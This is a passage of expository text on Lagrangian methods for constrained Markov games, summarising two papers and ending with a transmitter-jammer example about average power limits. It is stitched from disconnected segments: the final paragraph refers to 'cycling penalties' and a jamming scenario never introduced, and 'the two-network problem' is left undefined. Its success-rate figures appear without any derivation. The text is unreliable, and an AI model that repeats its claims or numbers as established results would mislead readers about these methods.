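If no single round gives a good policy, the agents can use the sequence of policies from all rounds. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) takes this approach for agents with separate rewards and shared limits. In each round, the agents solve the game with the current Lagrange multipliers, which the paper calls a Lagrangian game, and simulate it for a while to measure rewards and costs. They then update the multipliers and solve the next game. The solution is the resulting sequence of policies, so the agents never have to settle on one.

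A follow-up, *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, covers individual limits that depend on other agents' actions. Each agent keeps its own multipliers and updates them from its own observations. The paper reports that the policies converge to a feasible Nash equilibrium that varies over time.

Both methods rely on another algorithm to solve an unconstrained game in every round. For general-sum games, solving it can be as hard as the two-network problem, so the methods are practical mainly where a good solver already exists.

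The cycling penalties on power use would become part of the solution, and the power limits would hold on average over a long run. Whether the result is an equilibrium depends on which changes an agent may consider. If the transmitter must stay at or below 60 per cent at every moment, it cannot get messages through in more than 42 per cent of slots. But if it only has to average 60 per cent, as the solution itself does, it can learn the jamming cycle and send when the jammer is quiet, which would raise the figure to about 51 per cent. A jammer that timed its noise in the same way, against a transmitter that kept to the original cycle, could reduce the figure to about 34 per cent.
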